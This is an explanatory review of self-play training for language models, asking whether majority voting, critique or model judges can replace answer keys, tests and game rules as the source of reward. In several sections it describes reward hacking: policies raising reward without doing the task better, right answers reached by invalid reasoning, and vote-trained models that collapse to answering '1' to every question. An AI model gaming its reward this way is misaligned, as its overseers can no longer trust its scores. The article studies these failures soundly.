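# Can Peer Critique Replace External Verification When Language Models Train by Self-Play?

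## What is peer-judged self-play, and what counts as external verification?

Peer-judged self-play trains language models by letting the models themselves decide which answers earn a reward. One copy of a model may write a problem and several copies attempt it. The copies then vote, criticise each other's work or deliver a verdict, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely next time. It is an open question whether this can replace external verification. External verification is a check of correctness that does not depend on any model's opinion, such as an answer key, executed tests, the rules of a game or a proof checker.

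Much of the recent progress in machine reasoning has depended on external checks, which are in short supply. Good human-written problems are getting harder to find as developers run out of internet data, according to *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Verified answers are also expensive, and *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training on few labels, treats that cost as a basic bottleneck. Law, medicine and agriculture lack checkable training data, so *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) tries to synthesise some. For other tasks, no answer key could exist even in principle. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short story or a long negotiation with a customer can turn out well in several ways. It adds that once tasks reach expert difficulty, even experts may need a model's help to find the errors.

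### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for producing answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts that rule by trial and reward. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the training program samples a group of G answers from the current policy, and some scoring procedure gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The program then computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

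$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's G rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

Finally, the program changes the model's weights θ so as to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

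Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The objective rewards raising this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio far from 1 in a single update, and the last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Many self-play systems use the same weights for every role, so an update that changes how the model answers also changes how it judges.

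In a made-up example, a model is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 60. The correct answer is 12. Of eight sampled answers, three say 12, four say 10 (they forgot 1 and 60 itself) and one says 8. An answer key gives the three correct answers a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the reasoning that led to 12 more likely and the rest less likely. If the reward goes to the most common answer instead, the four 10s get an advantage of +1 and the other four answers, including the three correct ones, get −1. The same formula produces both results because it uses only the rewards, whether or not they went to correct answers.

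If all eight answers to a question receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of about 78,000 mathematics problems from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. On roughly 88% of the problems, the answers were all right or all wrong, usually all right. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks by only 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. The shortage of problems with answer keys is therefore worse than their number suggests, because a stronger model gets more of them right every time and learns nothing from those.

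Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare outcomes more influence on the weight update. A single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, twice what each of three correct answers gets. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some researchers drop the division, but this weakens the signal from hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most useful ones. With an answer key, a rare success is real, but a peer may have marked a wrong answer correct, in which case the division amplifies the peer's mistake.

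### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an external check to determine the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave the best-known demonstration. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic, sampling 16 answers to each question. A rule compared the final answer with the key, or a compiler ran the program against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags. On AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, the model's single-answer accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

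DeepSeek kept learned reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, out of this stage. Its researchers had observed that using such models in large-scale training tends to lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They did need learned scorers for the later, general-purpose R1 model, because questions about helpfulness have no answer key. They used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, having found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

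But an answer key checks only the final answer and ignores how the model reached it. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one is counterfeit, and the task is to find it in the fewest weighings. The model's solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Those sides are far from equal even when every coin is genuine, so the deductions that follow are worthless. The solution still earns full reward because its final answer, two weighings, happens to be right.

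Let α be the chance that the policy reasons validly and ε the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is α + ε(1 − α), and a policy can raise the second term by getting better at guessing. Ye and colleagues examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. Another language model, Claude, judged which reasoning was flawed, so the figure is itself a peer judgement and includes any errors Claude made.

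A different kind of evidence suggests that training can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with RLVR on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut its reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning mattered less to the answer after training. On 17, a second model became less able to reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. Accuracy still went up. A critic that reads the steps could in principle catch flaws in reasoning that an answer key misses, which is probably the best argument for peer critique even where keys exist.

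### Why board games had it easier

Self-play became well known through board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaZero by having it play both sides, starting from random play with no knowledge of chess, shogi or Go except the rules. The rules determined the score at the end of each game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion engine, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against it. The scoring method did not have to improve as the program did, because checkmate is equally easy to recognise whether beginners or superhuman programs produce it. The score also measured exactly what the researchers wanted the program to do, which was win.

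Language self-play copies the structure of self-play in games but has no game rules to determine the reward. Typically, a challenger writes a question and a solver answers it. In the general scheme that *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes, a verifier or a self-consistency step then produces the reward. These two options are very different, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses both. It rewards the solver for matching the majority answer when checking an answer is about as hard as finding it, and for passing test cases when checking is much easier, as in programming. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls getting a reliable reward the central obstacle for this line of work, and its solution is to write programs that a formal verifier can prove correct.

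Most researchers have chosen problems whose answers can be verified externally. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that existing language self-play mainly targets code and mathematics, and *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a literature survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), found the same. Results from those fields therefore may not carry over to essays or medical advice.

### Five sources of reward

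What separates the possible rewards is the information that each one adds to what the policy already contains.

| Reward source | What earns the reward | What comes from outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Matching a key, passing tests, satisfying a proof checker | Evidence about this particular answer |
| Agreement | Giving the answer that most samples share | Nothing beyond the question |
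| Rated critique | Writing a critique that peers rate highly, or an answer that holds up under one | Whatever the critic knows, or can look up, that the author does not |
| Judge's verdict | Persuading a model that rates answers without seeing the correct one | The judge's own training and any written criteria |
| Debate win | Beating an opposing model before a judge | The judge's contribution, plus faults the opponent gains by exposing |

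External checks can be wrong. A test suite can miss a bug, and a proof checker can certify a formal statement that doesn't capture the original question. These checks still count as external because their errors do not come from the policy. Yang and colleagues distinguish external rewards from tool use: running Python while reasoning does not by itself give a model an external reward. If a judge marks the final answer, the reward is still the judge's verdict.

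Agreement adds the least new information. A vote reflects what the policy already tends to say, so when samples share a mistake, like the four that left out 1 and 60, the vote selects it. Rewarding the model's own confidence has the same weakness. Voting can still help, because wrong answers often differ from each other while right ones match, but the improvement then comes from knowledge the model already had.

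Critique can help, depending on the critic. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on models that revise answers in response to written feedback. It reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer, and that internal feedback cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Feedback based on tool output, such as an error message from a failed test, brings in information from outside the model. Debate shows a similar pattern, helping only when the participants really differ, and it does not consistently beat simpler single-model methods. Most of this evidence comes from models revising answers with their weights fixed. Training could make the results worse by feeding shared errors back into the weights, or better by teaching the critics something.

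A judge draws on its training, which may include many human preferences, and sometimes on a rubric (a written list of criteria). Having a rubric can matter more than which model is the judge. Yu, Mou and colleagues gave nine models 150 test cases built to exploit a judge's bias toward length, formatting or tone. Without a rubric, the models' average accuracy at picking the better response ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, roughly chance level. With one, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point out what the judge would miss, but it is rewarded for winning even if it is wrong.

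### Measuring whether anything improved

Three measures of accuracy recur in the experiments. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer among several samples is correct. These measures can differ widely for the same policy. If a policy answers the divisor question with 12, the correct answer, with probability 3/8 and with 10 with probability 1/2, its pass@1 on that question is 37.5% and its pass@8 is 1 − (5/8)⁸, or about 98%. With enough samples, its majority answer is almost always 10, which is wrong.

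It therefore matters which measure of accuracy improved. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME at pass@1 and 86.7% when a vote over samples chose the answer. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised majority accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems but left pass@k unchanged. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) likewise describes RLVR as raising single-sample accuracy while narrowing the range of answers. This suggests sharpening, in which the model more reliably gives answers it could already produce some of the time.

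These measures are of little use if the training reward is also used to evaluate the model. A policy rewarded for agreement could answer 10 every time and get a perfect score. Correctness should instead be measured on held-out problems, with a check that training never used. In mathematics and code, researchers can do this easily by withholding the answer keys during training and using them afterwards, which is why most of the evidence on peer judgement comes from those two fields. Because answer keys don't check reasoning, a right answer reached by nonsense, like the two weighings for the coins, still counts as a success.

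## Which self-play systems still depend on an outside check?

In the self-play systems below, models supply the problems and the opponents, but a Python interpreter, the rules of a game or an answer key determines which answers are correct. SAGE is a partial exception because its model writes many of the reference answers itself. Researchers often describe self-play systems as self-evolving or as learning from zero data. These labels are mostly fair about the source of the training problems, since people wrote few or none of them, but misleading about how answers are checked.

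### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to write coding tasks and then solve them. Each task starts from a program p, an input i and the output o that p returns for i. As proposer, the model writes p and i, and Python runs the program to get o. As solver, it sees part of this triplet and has to supply the rest:

- In deduction, it predicts o from p and i.
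- In abduction, it receives p and o and looks for an input that works. If p sorts a list and removes duplicates, and o is [1, 3], then [3, 1, 3] and [1, 3] are both correct, because Python simply runs p on whatever the solver suggests.
- In induction, it receives half of a set of input–output pairs with a short description, and writes a program that must also reproduce the hidden pairs.

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on s̄, the share of several attempts that the solver gets right:

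$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the combined reward, a wrong but well-formatted response gets −0.5 and a malformed one gets −1.

The proposer's reward favours tasks that the solver barely manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts earns 0.875, while four earn only 0.5. Favouring such hard tasks is fairly safe here because the proposer never supplies the answer, so it can't make a task look hard by attaching a wrong one. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

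The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned a great deal in pretraining. Before this stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, averaged 23.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 27.5% for the plain Qwen2.5-7B. Afterwards it averaged 39.1%, slightly ahead of the plain model's 38.4%. Its average on three coding benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems.

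The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter coder to 13.2 for the 14-billion one. They were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, whose combined score rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. Ordinary RLVR on curated problems brought the same Llama model to 20.5%. The Qwen models also started as base models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, scored 37.0% in mathematics without self-play. Any reasonable post-training might therefore have produced some of the improvement.

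*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models that have random weights instead of a pretrained model. A generator writes programs for a minimal universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any computation, and a learner predicts the bytes they output. With more computing power, the learner got better at predicting natural text, images and music that it had never trained on, though the researchers used some natural data to choose training settings. The correct next byte always came from running the program, so the machine serves as the outside check, as Python does in Absolute Zero.

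### SAGE and its self-written answer key

Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, gave one model four roles. A Challenger writes problems, a Planner outlines a solution, a Solver answers, and a Critic scores the problems and the plans. The rewards are:

$$r_{\text{challenger}} = \tfrac{1}{3}q + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-\bar{s}) + \tfrac{1}{3}f \qquad r_{\text{planner}} = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

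$$r_{\text{solver}} = 0.2\,p + 0.6\,v + 0.2\,f \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = f$$

Here q and p are the Critic's scores for the problem and the plan, v is the verifier's score for the answer, s̄ is the Solver's average verifier score over several attempts, and f is a score for correct formatting. All run from 0 to 1. If q is below 0.7, the Challenger's reward omits the difficulty term and gives the other two terms a weight of one half each. If p is below 0.3, the Solver works without the plan and its reward counts p as 0.

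In SAGE, the verifier contributes the largest share of the Solver's reward, and Peng and colleagues state that the verifier, not the Critic, determines correctness. The Critic is rewarded only for formatting, so training gives it no feedback on the quality of its scores. SAGE therefore provides little evidence about whether models can learn to critique well.

A verifier can compare an answer with the reference perfectly and still mark it wrongly if the reference is wrong. Peng and colleagues began with 500 problems from standard mathematics and coding datasets, which came with answers or tests. For each new problem, the Challenger also writes the reference answer or the tests, and the validation they describe checks that these can be parsed and run. The difficulty term makes the effect of a wrong reference worse because it is largest when the Solver never matches the reference, which is very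 likely when the reference is wrong. The main protection is the Critic's threshold of 0.7, which is a peer judgement. Cowsik and colleagues met a similar problem when they considered rewarding their generator for difficulty. They dropped the idea because a program can be made arbitrarily hard to predict by having it output random bytes.

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SAGE's validation accuracy peaked at 69.5% between steps 100 and 140, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. Meanwhile, the pool of accepted problems grew from 1,136 to more than 20,000. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model over-specialised on its own curriculum, but a build-up of wrong reference answers would produce the same pattern.

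Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose modestly, from 40.4% to 42.0% for the 3B model, from 47.6% to 50.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 55.7% to 55.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The 7B model's headline gains were larger, from 17.5% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and from 28.0% to 38.7% on OlympiadBench, which covers competition mathematics. But Zhao and colleagues had measured the untrained Instruct model at 25.5% and 37.6% on these two benchmarks. All three coding scores that Peng and colleagues list for the untrained Instruct model match Zhao and colleagues' scores for the non-Instruct version. If Zhao and colleagues' Instruct figures are the right comparison, both headline gains shrink to about one percentage point.

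Peng and colleagues also reran Absolute Zero for 200 steps, and the 3B Instruct model's average fell from 40.4% to 39.9%. They report a much larger drop on Qwen3-4B-Base, but four of the mathematics scores in that row are identical to those in the 7B row, so it is best to ignore that result.

### Games, where the rules keep score

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, where players trade resources. The game program scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, as in AlphaZero, so nobody needs to write an answer key. The training used no mathematics problems or human examples of play.

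When one model plays both sides, the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so their average is zero however well it plays. That average is a poor estimate of the reward either player should expect, because many games favour whoever moves first. Suppose, for illustration, that the first player wins 80% of games, loses 10% and draws 10%. Its average reward is +0.7, and the second player's is −0.7. With zero as the baseline, most of what the first player writes gets a positive advantage, including bad moves that happened to go unpunished. Over infinitely many games the effect of this baseline would cancel out, because a model can't make everything it might write more likely at once. In a finite batch it doesn't cancel, which adds noise to the update.

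Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) keeps a separate running average b for each game G and each player p:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\, R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}$$

R is the player's result in game τ, and α sets how slowly the average changes. Once the averages settle in the example, the first player's advantage is only +0.3 for a win and −1.7 for a loss, while the second player's is +1.7 for a win. Unexpected results now have the most influence. The mean squared advantage falls from 0.9 to 0.41, so the updates are less noisy. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is legitimate because subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the player's actions leaves the expected update unchanged.

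SPIRAL's training collapsed without the separate averages. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mean score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With the separate averages, the model kept reasoning at length and its mean score rose from 40% to 47%.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative game. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason at length, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which partners share one score. The rewards are the result in tic-tac-toe, the chips won or lost in poker and one point for each card played successfully in Hanabi. A small bonus for valid moves, a penalty of 10 for invalid ones and a term favouring short responses complete the reward. Because points can arrive during a game, they gave each turn k its own advantage:

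$$R_k^{p} = \sum_{k'=k}^{K} r_{k'}^{p}, \qquad A_k^{p} = R_k^{p} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R}^{p})$$

A turn gets credit only for what happens from that turn onwards, compared with the average for the same player role p.

Yuan and colleagues tested the separate averages by removing them. Without them, the poker-trained model's normalised score on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game it had not trained on, fell from 63.9 to 35.7 when playing first and from 62.1 to 21.5 when playing second. Results were more mixed for the tic-tac-toe model, which did better at its own game as first player without the separate averages. Removing them had only a mild effect on the Hanabi model, as one would expect when both players get similar rewards.

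RAE also has trouble with large numbers of games, because each running average needs many plays to become accurate. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 26 new games and then varied their rules and board sizes. With hundreds of variants, training visited each one only a few times. RAE's scores on this collection typically peaked within 40 steps and then fell below the starting point for most of the run. Their replacement, CRAB, estimates the expected result as

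$$b_i = \frac{K\bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

where ȳ is the average of K other plays of the same game in the batch, m is a prediction from the game's features, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. CRAB also subtracts a term for how good the player's current position is. It did better than RAE on all four models they trained.

A game written by a language model is a trustworthy check only if its program implements the intended rules. Li and colleagues kept the reward code fixed. They also had a second model, from a different family, independently program each game from the same description, and they discarded any game where the two versions ever disagreed about an outcome. Both models could still misread a rule in the same way, so the researchers compared ten of the accepted games with their descriptions by hand. This is a useful compromise because models helped build the check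 but could not change it once training began.

### How far game skill carries over

Several groups have used the SPIRAL method to test whether training on games like tic-tac-toe improves reasoning about mathematics and science, which matters more than better play at the games themselves. Their averages cover different benchmarks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Trained by | Starting model | Before self-play (%) | After (%) |
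|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, after imitation | 60.6 | 62.5 |
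| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, after imitation | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, after imitation | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-9B, after imitation | 62.7 | 63.8 |

"After imitation" means that the model had first learned to copy the games of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The raw base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while models that had already had some other training gained at most about 3. In Li and colleagues' experiments, imitation produced most of the gain, raising Qwen3-4B-Base from 45.5% to 60.6% before any self-play. In Liu and colleagues' earlier experiments, however, self-play alone reached 44.5%, compared with 39.7% for imitation of the same larger model. The baselines for the two Qwen base models also call for some caution, because their starting scores on two of the eight benchmarks came from a different test procedure.

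In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base with the official code and got worse results than Liu and colleagues had reported. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, their trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, while Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The difference between 45% and 50% is only two problems, but the gap between 45% and 61.6% is harder to attribute to chance. Feng and colleagues trained on two GPUs and Liu and colleagues on eight, so a smaller run could explain part of that gap.

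Feng and colleagues think winning a game is too crude a signal. A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which doesn't help with algebra, instead of learning more useful habits such as listing cases and computing expected values. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the more general habits transfer. They used GPT-4.1 to label reasoning patterns late in training. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures show that the habits occur in both games and mathematics, but not that the games caused them.

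To favour general reasoning habits, Feng and colleagues multiplied each game's advantage by GPT-4's rating of how abstract the reasoning was, then added a second GPT-4 rating for reasoning that deepened over the game. Part of the reward therefore comes from a judge. When the first rating is zero, the reward depends only on the second rating, and the result of the game has no effect. Their model reached 60% on AMC-23.

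MARSHAL reports its best-known gains for models working in groups. In AutoGen, a framework in which models cooperate, the model trained on all three games raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.0 points, from 56.7% to 66.7%. In MAD, a framework in which models debate before a judge, it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 7.6 points, from 37.9% to 45.5%. The AIME gain amounts to three of 30 problems. The GPQA-Diamond gain amounts to 15 of 198 questions, and each GPQA-Diamond score has a sampling error of about 3.5 points. The average gains over seven benchmarks were steadier, at 3.5 points in MAD and 3.0 in AutoGen.

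When the same model worked alone, training lowered its accuracy from 36.7% to 33.3% on AIME and from 39.4% to 34.9% on GPQA-Diamond. Its overall average still rose by two points, but most of that came from AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where it went from 39.8% to 52.0%. The untrained model had scored 85% on AQUA inside AutoGen, so the 39.8% it scored alone probably reflects trouble with the prompt or answer format more than with algebra. In MARSHAL, skill at working with other models may be most of what transferred. Yuan and colleagues' analysis of errors in MAD fits this, since the largest reduction was in failures such as ignoring another model's input or drifting off the task.

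Transfer from other kinds of game training also depends on the model. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used guidance from a search through possible moves and raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode was already close to the ceiling in mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that training a 7B model only on puzzles can raise its best results on hard mathematics over many samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model carry out its approach at greater length, but also made it less likely to abandon a failing one.

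### What the other players contribute

Self-play seems to work better than training against a fixed opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. It had probably found weaknesses specific to that opponent. A model playing itself won only 51–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, so its matches were always close. In a more extreme case, Yuan and colleagues found that a model that learned Kuhn poker from a fixed expert scored zero on every other game they tried.

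Adapting problems to the learner also helps. When Cowsik and colleagues drew programs from a fixed random distribution, the learner improved far more slowly than with a generator that adapted to it. In SAGE, leaving the Challenger untrained lowered the 3B model's average from 42.0% to 39.5%, and leaving the Critic untrained lowered it to 40.4%, though the Critic's training concerned only formatting.

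These comparisons all changed the opponent, the source of problems or the training of one role, but kept the same method of marking. They are good evidence that models can give each other useful practice, but they don't show whether models can also do the marking. Testing that requires removing the checker, as researchers do when they label self-written questions by majority vote.

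## What happens when models are rewarded for agreeing?

A majority vote is the simplest replacement for a checker. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards the samples that gave the most common answer. Accuracy often rises quickly at first, sometimes as fast as it does with an answer key. But if training goes on long enough, many models learn to give consistent but wrong answers, and some end up giving the same answer to every question.

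### The majority-vote reward

For each question, a training step works like this:

1. Sample N responses from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer aᵢ from each response and count how often each answer occurs.
3. Take the most common answer, â, as the label.
4. Give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Update the policy with GRPO or a similar method. The updated policy casts the votes in the next step.

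In symbols:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are smaller than 20. Of eight samples, five give the correct answer, 8, two give 9 because they counted 1 as a prime, and one gives 7 because it left out 2. GRPO gives the five correct samples an advantage of about +0.77 and the three wrong ones about −1.29, the same values they would get if the rewards came from an answer key.

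Now suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, and the model is asked how the final price compares with the original. The correct answer is 4% lower. Five samples give "unchanged", two give "4% lower" and one gives "4% higher". The advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29, but this time the update makes the two correct samples less likely. If training continues until all eight samples agree with the original majority, the mean reward rises from 0.625 to 1 on both questions. Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 100% on the primes but falls from 25% to zero on the price, a difference that the reward doesn't show. Once every sample agrees, all the advantages are zero, so more training on the price question can't restore the correct answer.

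Cases like the price question seem to be common. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems during this kind of training. Problems that went from right to wrong outnumbered those the model had truly learned, and the damage was permanent once the vote settled on a wrong answer. Average accuracy can still rise because the model also becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve.

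### TTRL and its large early gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, made the best-known case for the method. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. They trained each model on the questions of a benchmark, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. For each question, 64 responses voted and 32 of them went into the update. They ran this separately on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond, AMC (another set of competition problems) and MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The averages over all four were:

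| Starting model | Before TTRL (%) | After TTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.4 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without its thinking mode | 53.8 | 64.5 |

On MATH-500, the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. This is well above the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy, where pass@1 would have stopped if training had only taught the model to repeat its original votes. Voting among the trained model's answers raised accuracy further. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. Zuo and colleagues attribute these gains to the model voting again at every step, so that a better policy produces better labels. They also trained the 7B model on MATH-500 with the real answers, and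 the run with voted labels came close to matching it. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The low starting scores probably exaggerate the gains. Qwen2.5-32B starts slightly below the 7B version of the same model, which is hard to believe as a measure of mathematical ability. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the mid-level ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments), with a limit of 3,072, and fell to an average of 624 after training. The untrained model was probably running out of space, or failing to state its answer in the required form, on problems it could solve. Voting helps with this because a response without a readable answer will rarely match the majority.

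Models that already had good answering habits usually gained less. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied TTRL to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and raised its average over the same four benchmarks from 39.5% to 46.0%, less than half the gain of the plain Qwen2.5-7B. But better formatting can't easily explain every result. TTRL raised DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B's AIME 2024 score from 51.7% to 69.2%, or about five more problems out of 30, even though the model had already gone through expensive training in reasoning.

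The method helped less when the model had less relevant knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each MATH-500 level separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

### Training past the peak

TTRL used small sets of questions. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried essentially the same reward with more questions and longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections: 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, 919 old AIME problems, and DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Each training step used 16 questions and 32 responses per question. For comparison, they also trained the same model using the answer keys. They tested both versions on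 AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data.

At first, training with voting worked about as well as training with the answer key. On MATH and the old AIME problems, the two methods reached the same peak accuracy, within statistical error. On DAPO, voting reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with the key. In all three cases, the model's accuracy peaked at roughly twice its starting level. These results are stronger evidence for voting than TTRL's main scores because the test questions were new to the model.

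Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked between steps 400 and 600, then collapsed on all three tests, while the version with the answer key kept improving slowly. As accuracy fell, the reward rose sharply and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. By step 1,200, the model was answering every question with 1 and a stretch of incoherent text. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the data. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pretraining, stayed stable on MATH but also collapsed on DAPO.

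Nothing in the reward discourages this. Always answering 1 earns as much as solving every problem correctly, and it is much easier to learn. In the price example, a wrong answer became dominant on one question, but here a single answer became dominant on all of them. This can happen because the same weights produce every answer.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and accuracy did not fall. They guess that the model soon settles on one answer per question, after which all the samples get the same reward and the updates stop. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement in general. If they are right, TTRL may have avoided collapse partly because it used so few questions.

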